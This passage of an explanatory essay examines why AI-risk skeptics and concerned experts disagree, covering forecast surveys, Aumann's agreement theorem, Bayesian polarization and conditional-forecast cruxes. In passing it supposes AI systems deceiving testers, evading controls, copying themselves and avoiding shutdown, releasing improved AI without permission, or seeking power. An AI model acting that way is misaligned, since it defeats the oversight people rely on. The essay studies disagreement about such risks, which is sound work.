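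What the groups clearly disagree about is timing:

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.) The groups largely agreed that AI will become highly capable. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the skeptics answered "never".

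Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after AI had mastered most mental work. Some important tasks might continue to need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI's physical skills, which it would need to gain control of resources, could lag far behind its mental ones. Societies might also decide not to deploy the technology widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics gave that outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%. One skeptic said the answer would have been very different if the question had been about later centuries.

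### Why the time horizon matters for the question of values

Suppose one person expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 and another expects it around 2400. They will give very different estimates for 2100 and similar ones for 3023, even if they want exactly the same things. A general wish for AI to turn out well should instead lower a person's estimates at every date. The skeptics' answers don't fit that pattern, since they put 20% on a bad outcome between 2200 and 3023.

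The concerned group gave a median probability of 38% to a future by 2100 in which powerful AI is in use and people in the median country rate their lives above 8 out of 10. The skeptics' median was 13.5%, so general pessimism doesn't explain the concerned group's views either. The concerned participants expected AI to change the world drastically, for better or worse, while the skeptics expected a more ordinary future. This looks like a difference in beliefs about how powerful the technology will be and how soon.

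But some biases depend on the date. Danger in 2045 threatens people's own plans and their children, while danger in 2600 affects no one alive today, so wishful thinking should lead people to underestimate near-term risks the most. Someone whose career depends on AI risk being urgent has a reason to overestimate those risks. Either bias would produce the pattern the study found, a wide gap for 2100 and a narrow one for 3023. The agreement about the next thousand years may not mean much in any case, since people who have no idea what will happen that far ahead may just choose middling numbers.

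Values also determine which of these disagreements matters. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will focus on the estimates for 2100, where the groups are far apart. For someone who gives people in the year 3000 the same weight, the relevant figures might be 30% and 40%, which are fairly close. But for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than centuries of misery, because it also rules out any recovery, the relevant figures are again 0.12% and 20%.

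### What the design could not separate

The organisers recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided AI researchers or forecasters are in general. The recruitment targets also left out most people with estimates between 1% and 10%, who might have been the easiest to persuade. The skeptics had all taken part in the tournament, where they had a chance to hear the case for AI risk and still gave low estimates. Skeptics who hadn't taken part might have changed their estimates more.

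The participants' opinions also overlapped with their expertise. Every concerned participant was an expert of some kind, and nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Any difference in how the two groups reason could therefore come from their views on AI or from the habits of their fields. Including a machine learning expert who thinks the risk is negligible, or a superforecaster who is worried about it, would have helped to separate these explanations.

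Open Philanthropy's role creates a similar problem. Its staff recommended participants for the concerned group and reading for the skeptics, and one of its experts answered the skeptics' questions. Other recruits came through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give great weight to future generations. People in one network share reading and friends as well as values, so the concerned group's 11 estimates are not independent. If that group cared more about the distant future than the skeptics did, this study could not show whether that influenced its estimates.

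The study also had no comparison group that followed the news in April and May 2023 without joining the debate. Such a group would have shown how much estimates were falling regardless of the debate.

The organisers did not measure participants' values, which is the study's most important gap for the question of values against evidence. They could have asked how much weight people gave to future generations, or whether people would rather risk a disaster or needlessly delay a useful technology, and compared the answers with the estimates. They noticed that the skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early readers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody measured those traits either.

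## How rational people with the same values can go on disagreeing

After months of exchange in 2022 and eight weeks of argument in 2023, most of the gap between the low and high estimates of AI risk remained. The two sides could still want the same things. A theorem from 1976 implies that reasonable people who share their evidence will agree, but only under strict conditions, which people with identical values can fail to meet in several ways.

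### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior cannot hold different credences in an event if those credences are *common knowledge*. Credences are common knowledge when both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their credences, and trust each other, meet this condition. The theorem applies even if they have seen different evidence.

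Aumann's example is a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely at the start. One person tosses it once, sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Another tosses it once, sees tails and says 1/3. When they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Reaching agreement takes longer if they don't know how many times the other tossed the coin, because three heads and a tail also give 2/3. Each may then give more weight to their own tosses. But if they keep announcing revised numbers, the theorem implies that the numbers will eventually match.

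To prove this, suppose Nora's 0.12% and Hugo's 20% were common knowledge, and list every state of the world that this common knowledge leaves open. Nora's private information narrows the list to one part of it. Whichever part that is, her credence there must be 0.12%, or it would not be common knowledge. Since it is 0.12% in every part, the average over the whole list is also 0.12%, and this is the probability of catastrophe that someone with Nora's prior would give if they knew only that the truth was on the list. By the same argument, someone with Hugo's prior would give 20%. If Nora and Hugo share a prior, these two figures must be equal, so 0.12% and 20% could not both have been common knowledge.

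Knowing each other's credences is not enough to make two people agree. Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, a claim is true in states 1 and 4, and the actual state is 1. Kim can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, so Kim's credence is 1/2 either way. Lee can tell only whether the state is 4. It isn't, so Lee's credence is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, and they still disagree. But Lee doesn't know that Kim can do this, because Lee can't rule out state 3, in which Kim wouldn't know whether Lee's credence was 1/3 or 1. They can reach agreement by stating their credences aloud. Once Lee says "1/3", both know that the state isn't 4. If Kim still says "1/2", the state can't be 3 either, because Kim would then know that the claim was false. Lee then moves to 1/2 as well.

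If two people still disagree after a full exchange, their disagreement must therefore have another source. Even with the same values, they may have different priors or doubt each other's honesty or reasoning.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who had always had the same information could not rationally hold different credences, which would rule out different priors. Aumann remarked that his agreement theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But they may disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to Aumann that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant, in which case what they want would affect what they believe.

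### Is lasting disagreement dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that relaxing most of the theorem's conditions does little to justify disagreement. People don't need to be certain that they understood each other for the theorem to roughly hold, because a small chance of confusion justifies only a small difference in their estimates. They don't need to be perfect reasoners either. Cowen and Hanson cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two Bayesians have less than a 10% chance of still disagreeing by more than 10% after they exchange about a thousand bits. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament wrote more than five million words.

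Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that in an honest conversation, people with a common prior can never publicly predict the direction in which someone else will disagree with them. Suppose John and Mary see a car speed away. John says it is six years old, and Mary takes this into account and says three. If John makes equally good use of Mary's answer, she can't predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three. In practice, she can usually guess that it will be above three. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could likewise predict that the experts would give higher estimates than theirs, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed.

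Cowen and Hanson argue that people keep disagreeing because they start out believing that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this kind of belief in others, so Cowen and Hanson call most disagreement dishonest, meaning that people break standards they hold others to. They don't mean that people lie, since most of us sincerely believe what we say in an argument and deceive ourselves about why.

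Cowen and Hanson concede that people with different priors, or starting assumptions, can disagree however much information they share, and that philosophers and economists have not settled which differences in priors are rational. But they argue that if Mary thinks nature could just as easily have given her John's prior and John hers, she has no reason to prefer the one she got. This argument is persuasive for priors that people get by luck, but less so for a forecaster whose priors come from years of scored predictions.

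People can also have good evidence that they judge better than those who disagree with them. In the tournament, superforecasters had their forecasting records and AI experts had their knowledge of the field. Cowen and Hanson would answer that who judges better is also a factual question, so the two sides should pool their evidence on it too. That answer has some force here because nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so neither side had much reason to trust itself more.

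But even if Cowen and Hanson are right, the bias they describe is towards oneself, not towards a conclusion about AI. It would make a skeptic and a concerned expert equally stubborn, whatever they hoped or feared. It also seems to affect nearly everyone. Cowen and Hanson say it is very hard to find two people without many lasting disagreements, so a lasting disagreement about AI tells us little about what is special to AI.

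### What happens when evidence accumulates

People with different priors may still come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. If two people watch the same stream of data indefinitely, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close. The condition about zero matters because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at exactly 0%, as Yann LeCun has, would never change their estimate if we took the number literally, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

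The theorem also gives no indication of how long agreement will take. Nora and Hugo agreed that a finding had a likelihood ratio of 10, yet it moved their estimates further apart in percentage points. The table shows the effects of weaker and stronger evidence, including a reassuring finding with a ratio of 1/10.

| Agreed likelihood ratio | Nora | Hugo | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
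| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 58 | 6.5% | 94% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 100,000 | 99.2% | 99.996% | 0.8 |

The ratio of their odds stays at 208 in every row, so the gap between their *log-odds*, the logarithms of their odds, is fixed too. In base 10, Nora starts at −2.92 and Hugo at −0.60, and a likelihood ratio of 10 adds 1 to both. But someone who looked only at percentages would see them polarise until the likelihood ratio reached 58, then converge.

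Nora and Hugo are unlikely to reach the bottom of the table soon. The tournament's four resolved AI results had a combined likelihood ratio of at most about 65, and they concerned only the speed of AI progress. If Nora and Hugo saw evidence that strong about catastrophe itself, and both reasoned perfectly, they would end up further apart in percentage points than they started.

### The same report, opposite conclusions

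So far Nora and Hugo have agreed about how strong each finding is. People who start with the same credence can also end up with different ones because they disagree about how strong the findings are.

Suppose Ines and Paul both think there is a 50% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, and both read a report that it deceived its testers. Ines thinks such a report has a probability of 0.8 if the AI is dangerous and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so her odds go from 1 to 4 and her credence rises to 80%. Paul puts the probabilities at 0.5 and 0.6, a ratio of about 0.83, so his credence falls to 45%.

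This looks perverse, but Paul could have a reason. Perhaps he suspects that a really dangerous AI would hide its abilities, while testers can provoke a harmless one into odd behaviour. Suppose Ines and Paul agree on the following probabilities of an alarming report:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are reliable | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dangerous AIs hide and testers provoke harmless ones | 0.35 | 0.8 |

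Ines assumes the tests are reliable, while Paul thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they are. His probability of an alarming report is therefore (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.35) = 0.5 if the AI is dangerous and (1/3 × 0.2) + (2/3 × 0.8) = 0.6 if it is harmless. Their whole disagreement comes from how much they trust the tests. It doesn't require either of them to want AI to be safe, or to fear it more than the other does.

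*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a simpler example. Two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

Jern and colleagues worked out when people who agree about how causes produce evidence can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. This can happen only if the evidence depends on something besides whether the hypothesis is true, such as who is playing white in a chess game or how good the tests are. In simulations of such cases with randomly chosen probabilities, people diverged in about 5–12% of trials.

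If people agree on what a piece of evidence means, it can't raise one person's estimate and lower another's, so two opponents can't both move towards each other or both move apart. People usually think it reasonable for opponents to move closer and biased for them to move apart, but Jern and colleagues show that any causal structure that allows one allows the other. In the 2023 debate, the skeptics' median rose while the concerned group's fell, which a single piece of evidence with an agreed meaning could not have caused. Participants may have learned different things or interpreted the same things differently.

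Jern and colleagues discuss an experiment on nuclear power that resembles some arguments about AI. Supporters and opponents read the same description of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and both became more confident in their original views. The study's author attributed this to bias. But a supporter may think that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe industry contains them, while an opponent may think that a safe industry wouldn't have them. Jern and colleagues don't claim that this explains the result, only that the experiment can't rule it out. People who hear that a laboratory caught an AI system trying to evade its controls could split in the same way.

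In a test of whether people reason this way, 417 participants worked on a medical puzzle. A patient had one of four diseases, which belonged to two classes, and two test results contradicted each other. Past cases showed how common each disease was. In one version, the Bayesian response was to dismiss the result that pointed to a rare disease and become more confident in the original diagnosis. When participants also had to judge which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control version. Without that question, participants most often became less confident, so many did not give the Bayesian response.

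*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues) repeated the experiment with 314 people and found a similar pattern. An ideal reasoner's confidence would have risen from 65% to 83%, but participants' average confidence rose no more than in the control version. People seem to polarise less than they would if they followed Bayes' theorem, perhaps because they can keep only a few possibilities in mind. Rational divergence is therefore real but may be too weak to explain very large differences in beliefs.

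Trust in sources may matter more outside the laboratory, where people rarely see the evidence themselves. LMU Munich's *Polarization and disagreement* explains that small differences in background beliefs, including beliefs about which sources are reliable, can grow into large differences of opinion even when no one is biased. For example, someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate their products' dangers to look impressive will discount a company's warning, while someone who thinks they play the dangers down will take it very seriously.

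### Why more of the same evidence may not help

Suppose Ines and Paul keep reading reports of this kind, and 80% of them are alarming. Ines soon becomes almost certain that the AI is dangerous. Paul notices that 80% of the reports would be alarming if the tests were reliable and the AI dangerous, but also if the tests were unreliable and the AI harmless. He thought the second explanation twice as likely at the start, and no number of reports can change that, so his credence that the AI is dangerous settles at one in three.

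Ines and Paul now agree that about 80% of future reports will be alarming, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they still disagree about whether the AI is dangerous. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that people usually care about the underlying facts rather than the frequency of future signals. Economists judging a policy, for example, want to know its effects, not what the next estimate of them will be.

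The usual models of learning assume that people know what each signal means. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a vanishingly small doubt about this can prevent agreement. For every such model, they construct a slight uncertainty about the signals that makes two people nearly certain their beliefs will end up significantly different. Each expects to learn the truth but thinks the other will misread the same data.

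Their example is a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, we would start to suspect that the instruments were faulty. More of the same evidence can make people doubt what it means, and different people may start to doubt at different points.

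Under this result, whether disagreement lasts depends on how quickly people's credence falls as interpretations become more unusual. With some common assumptions, such as a normal distribution, people still end up agreeing. Even when they eventually drift apart, their beliefs can first stay close for a long time.

Ines and Paul could also run the tests on AI systems that both knew to be harmless. Reliable tests would give alarming results 20% of the time and unreliable ones 80%, so a few dozen trials would show which kind they had. So when people are stuck in a disagreement, checking whether a source is reliable may help more than collecting more of its reports. The participants in the 2023 debate could not check their sources this way, because nobody can test a theoretical argument about superhuman AI on cases where the outcome is known.

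### What would count against a Bayesian explanation

The political scientist John Bullock concludes that disagreement between partisans is "never clear evidence of bias". The Bayesian account still rules out some patterns of disagreement, and we would learn very little from it if it didn't.

One of them is changing your mind in a predictable direction. As with conditional forecasts, the credences a Bayesian might hold later must average to the current one. Before reading the report, Paul gives a 55% chance to an alarming one, which would take him to 45%, and a 45% chance to a reassuring one, which would take him to 56%. These average to 50%, where he started. Ines would go to 80% or 20% with equal probability. If bad news would raise her estimate, good news has to lower it. Someone who becomes more worried whenever an AI system misbehaves, but never less worried when one behaves well, is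 not updating as a Bayesian. (The reductions can be small if good behaviour is what the person expected.)

The skeptic in the 2023 debate who started at one in 100 million had broken this rule, and raised the estimate after noticing.

*Polarization is not standard Bayesian* argues that ordinary polarisation breaks the rule too. People sort themselves by place, profession and friends, so they can often foresee how their opinions will change. Someone who takes a job at an AI safety organisation and expects to be more worried in a year should, as a Bayesian, be more worried today. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that explanations like Jern and colleagues' cannot make such predictable changes rational, because those explanations keep the same rule. Dorst still thinks such changes can be rational, but gives up the standard assumptions to defend this. Predictable changes need not come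 from values, since new colleagues may just repeat one side's arguments more often.

A Bayesian's response also can't depend on whether the news is welcome. This prediction would best separate bias from different priors, but it is hard to test. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) explain that it may be rational to discard information far from what you already believe, because it is more likely to be wrong. If Nora dismisses an alarming study, she may be protecting a hope or reasonably doubting a surprising result. An experimenter who knows only her estimates before and after she read the study can't tell which, because a Bayesian's response depends on how likely Nora thought the result was under each hypothesis.

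### How experiments try to isolate motives

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2024) avoids this problem by sending people messages that should not affect their trust in the source. Participants first give their median guess for a quantity, such as a crime rate, meaning that they think the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A source then tells them that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess, and they judge whether the source is truthful.

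Suppose the source either always tells the truth or always lies. A truthful source says "higher" when the figure is higher, and a lying one says it when the figure is lower, each with a probability of 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a Bayesian learns nothing about the source, whatever their prior. But Thaler found that participants trusted the messages more when the content suited their politics, on immigration, crime, climate change, gun laws and several other topics. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, although real news about AI rarely comes in such a simple form.

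Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a test that works with realistic information. A Bayesian multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, and the order makes no difference. But people who learn early which conclusion they would like may treat all later information differently.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, people read reasons for and against real American ballot propositions and learned, either before or after, which party's politicians supported each one. The endorsements strongly influenced how people said they would vote, but their timing made no difference. A Bayesian who trusts their own party's judgment would respond the same way, so Little and Nunnari found no sign of motivated reasoning.

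In their second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Order can also affect memory for other reasons, but the contrast between the two studies suggests that arguing itself biases people.

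Little and Nunnari assigned the sides at random, so the bias they found can't have come from the participants' values. The 2023 project on AI risk put people into opposing groups and paid them to argue, which may have encouraged them to defend their positions. Even clear evidence of motivated reasoning in an AI debate would therefore not show whether people were protecting something they cared about or just trying to win.

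Expertise may not protect people from motivated reasoning either. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found more of it on complex topics than on simple ones, and found that higher cognitive ability sometimes made it worse. But *Bayesian or biased?* found that more analytic people came closer to the Bayesian answer on political questions. AI risk is complex, but none of these experiments was about AI.

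These tests also share a limitation. They measure how people respond to new information, and someone who is very confident because they want something to be true will respond much like someone who is equally confident because of good evidence. Gelpí and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,206 people, some of whom learned that one answer to a puzzle would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. This didn't significantly change how they responded to evidence. But when the puzzle was about why a lake or soil had become acidic, liberals and moderates started out more inclined to blame human activity, whatever the initial information favoured. Their politics may have influenced that starting belief, or they may have known more about pollution. The 2023 debate has the same problem on a larger scale, because the two groups were already far apart before it began.

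## Conditional forecasts: would agreed facts bring agreed risk estimates?

If two people disagree about the risk of catastrophe only because they expect different events to happen first, their estimates should match once both assume that one of those events has happened. In the 2023 debate, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the skeptics and the concerned participants to make such conditional estimates for 37 questions, a few of them near-duplicates, on subjects from war between major powers to AI systems that evade shutdown. For every assumed event, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was at least 13 times the skeptics'.

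### How the test works

Let U be the catastrophe and C an earlier event that might make it more or less likely. The rule that conditional forecasts must average out to a person's overall estimate is then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

where P(U|C) is the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and P(U|not C) is the probability if it doesn't. Two people can therefore disagree about P(U) because they disagree about how likely the event is, about what would follow, or both.

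Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair, Alice and Bob, who put the risk at 1% and 40%. Both say it would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether the growth will happen, so they will nearly agree on the risk once they know.

To look for real questions like this, participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. Participants estimated P(C) and P(U|C) for each question, and the organisers calculated P(U|not C) from the formula.

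One of the hour-long questions was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment? Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave these answers (both names are aliases):

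| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find this | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Overall risk of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |

Yael thinks the finding is about twice as likely as Blake does. But if Yael accepted Blake's 15%, Yael's estimate of the risk would become 0.15 × 30.5 + 0.85 × 19.4 = 21.1%, which removes only about 1.8 of the 22.7 percentage points between them. If Blake accepted Yael's 31.5% instead, Blake's estimate would stay at 0.20%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how dangerous AI would be whether or not evaluators make the finding. The gap widens to 30.3 points if both assume that evaluators make it, and narrows to 19.2 if both assume that they don't.

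Blake would react less than the typical skeptic, whose estimate would rise from 0.10% to 1%. The median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, against 25% for the median concerned participant. A skeptic who accepted the 25% would put the risk at roughly 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.33%. That closes about a fifth of the gap between the groups' initial medians in log-odds, but only about 0.2 percentage points of it. (The calculation is rough because each median may come from a different person.)

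### Measuring what a question is worth

To compare questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. The *value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to a question to improve their forecast of the catastrophe. It uses a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here q is the old estimate, p is the new one, and the logarithms are in base 10. The value of information averages this over the two possible answers:

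VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of some other event at 35%. They would raise their risk estimate to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The divergences of these estimates from 20% are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. The most informative question possible is whether the catastrophe will happen, because the answer would move the estimate to 0% or 100%. Its value for this person would be 0.217. The event's value is about 2% of that maximum, which is typical of the questions that the concerned group found most useful.

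The *value of discrimination* is how much two people should expect a question to reduce their disagreement. It starts from a measure of how far apart two estimates, a and b, are:

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

This simplifies to the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds, so it combines the two ways of measuring convergence that gave such different pictures of Nora and Hugo. The value of discrimination is then

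VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

where w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event. To find it, take the square root of the product of their odds, and turn the result back into a probability. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460, which gives compromise odds of 0.285 and a probability of 22.2%. A positive value of discrimination marks a *convergent crux*, which should narrow the disagreement, and a negative one marks a *divergent crux*, which should widen it.

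For Blake and Yael, D is 0.4928 now. It would be 0.6961 if evaluators made the finding and 0.4011 if they didn't, so its expected value is about 0.4665, a fall of just over 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by their exact figure, 5.35%, and report an expected gap of 21.48 percentage points. But 5.35% is the fall in D, not the fall in the percentage-point gap. Weighting the gap in each case by its probability gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

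This plain average is the gap that would remain if Blake and Yael both gave the finding a 22.2% chance and changed nothing else. In percentage points, then, a question is expected to narrow a gap like theirs only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. The gap shrinks when the more worried person thinks bad news is likelier than the other does, since the compromise lowers their probability of that news, and it grows when the more worried person thinks good news is likelier.

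### The questions that would narrow or widen the gap

Pairing each of the 11 skeptics with each of the 11 concerned participants gave 121 pairs. The METR question, which the organisers asked in ten-minute and hour-long versions, was the best convergent crux for 49 of them. The next most common, about an AI that writes and releases improved AI software without permission, was the best for only seven. For the median pair, the METR question removed about 5% of the disagreement.

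Some pairs would narrow their disagreement more. A skeptic called Flint gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. Because their expectations differ so much, learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. Even after the finding, though, Flint would put the risk at 1.3% and Riley at 35%.

Both groups thought that evaluators probably wouldn't make the finding described in the METR question by 2030. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned participants, whose median estimate would fall from 25% to 22.8% if 2030 passed without the finding, rather than from both groups moving towards a figure in the middle. If evaluators did make the finding, both Blake and Yael would become more worried and end up further apart.

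The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, will say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk has halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would lower a 30% risk estimate to 15% if it happened, or raise it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, gave it a 1% chance and would keep the same risk estimate either way. At the compromise probability of about 4.8%, Riley's estimate would probably rise, and the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 32.9. Rosenberg and colleagues report 33.1, again because they apply the percentage change in D, here a rise of 10.33%.

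Claire may have entered the wrong figure. One skeptic entered the same number by mistake and later corrected it to one in a million. With the corrected figure, the disagreement would grow by 10.8%, so the conclusion is the same.

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would ignore the researchers' change of mind. One explained that if people's current arguments were unconvincing, reversing them wouldn't make those people more convincing. The concerned group found this question more informative than any other due to resolve by 2030. The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably not planning to conform, since people whose judgment you trust have probably seen something that would change your mind if they change theirs.

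Other questions were surprisingly unimportant. For six of them, the median value of information was zero in both groups, so at least half of the people who answered would not have changed their estimates at all:

- Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030?
- Will AI alone write five review articles in reputable journals and five of Apple's top-ten apps?
- Will researchers publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems pursuing *convergent instrumental subgoals*, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any aim?
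- Will at least 40 of 100 experts from other fields, such as neuroscience and anthropology, agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals?
- Will one of the two main American parties be at least twice as likely as the other to call AI a top priority?
- Will the US government require companies to test AI systems before deploying them?

The groups disagreed sharply about some of these events. For example, the concerned group's median probability that the US would require testing was 80%, and the skeptics' was 10%. So people can expect very different AI policies without this explaining any of their disagreement about the risk. In some cases the wording may be the reason. Both groups considered convergent subgoals important, but one concerned participant thought four examples would be easy to produce, and another couldn't tell what would count.

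### Does explosive growth make catastrophe more likely?

One of the hour-long questions was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Even the lowest answer in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest among the skeptics, 11.2%. If this difference in growth forecasts explained their disagreement about the risk, the groups should agree about what such growth would mean for the risk.

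They didn't, and neither did the people within each group:

| If explosive growth happens, the risk is | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 |
| Lower | 6 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 4 |

The participants who would become more worried saw such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. One concerned participant, Xander, would lower their risk estimate to perhaps 25%, noting that anyone who observes a year of explosive growth has survived it.

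These disagreements are hard to explain by people's hopes or fears. If the concerned participants' fears determined how they interpreted events, most would probably have found explosive growth alarming, but six of the 11 found it reassuring. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that debates about AI should focus less on whether such growth will happen and more on what it would imply. Given these numbers, that seems right to me, because people who agreed that growth would happen would still disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

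### The search for better questions

The debate may have failed to find the right questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for them more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch represents an event happening or not, and each path ends in a revised risk estimate. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asked which events would substantially change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions.

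After quick forecasts narrowed the list of questions, eight superforecasters who had been skeptics in the 2023 debate rated the most promising ones in more detail, along with some popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Eleven concerned experts answered smaller selections. The superforecasters' average estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews, on average, nine times as informative as the popular ones.

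Both groups' most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting housing or work. If this happened, the experts would raise their risk estimates 1.9-fold on average, and the superforecasters would raise theirs 13.4-fold. But one superforecaster accounted for almost all of the 13.4-fold increase. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, while the other seven would, on average, not change theirs. The superforecasters' top question for later decades was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response would fail to reduce the danger of a repeat. This question also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion.

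McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters to assume several events at once, which no one had been asked to do in the 2023 debate. They used the two events just described and two others: experts concluding that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible and cheap to make, and developers shutting down an expensive AI system because it had sought power. Each superforecaster estimated the probability and consequences of all 16 combinations. Their average estimate of the extinction risk had reached 0.94% by then because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold since the earlier survey, perhaps in response to the news or after thinking through the scenarios. The average would rise 10.7-fold, to about 10%, if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

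Even after four alarming events, these superforecasters would be less worried than the experts were without assuming any of them. That is a clear failure to converge in percentage points, but the superforecasters' odds would rise from about one twentieth of the experts' starting odds to more than half. The experts didn't forecast the combinations and would presumably have become more worried too, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap would remain. The results still suggest that a few shared facts could matter much more together than the 5% figure for a single question implies.

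The samples are too small to say reliably which questions are best. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) could eventually provide a larger one. It is a public series on a forecasting website where anyone can estimate extinction risk if each of four informative events does or doesn't happen.

### Why different answers need not mean different values

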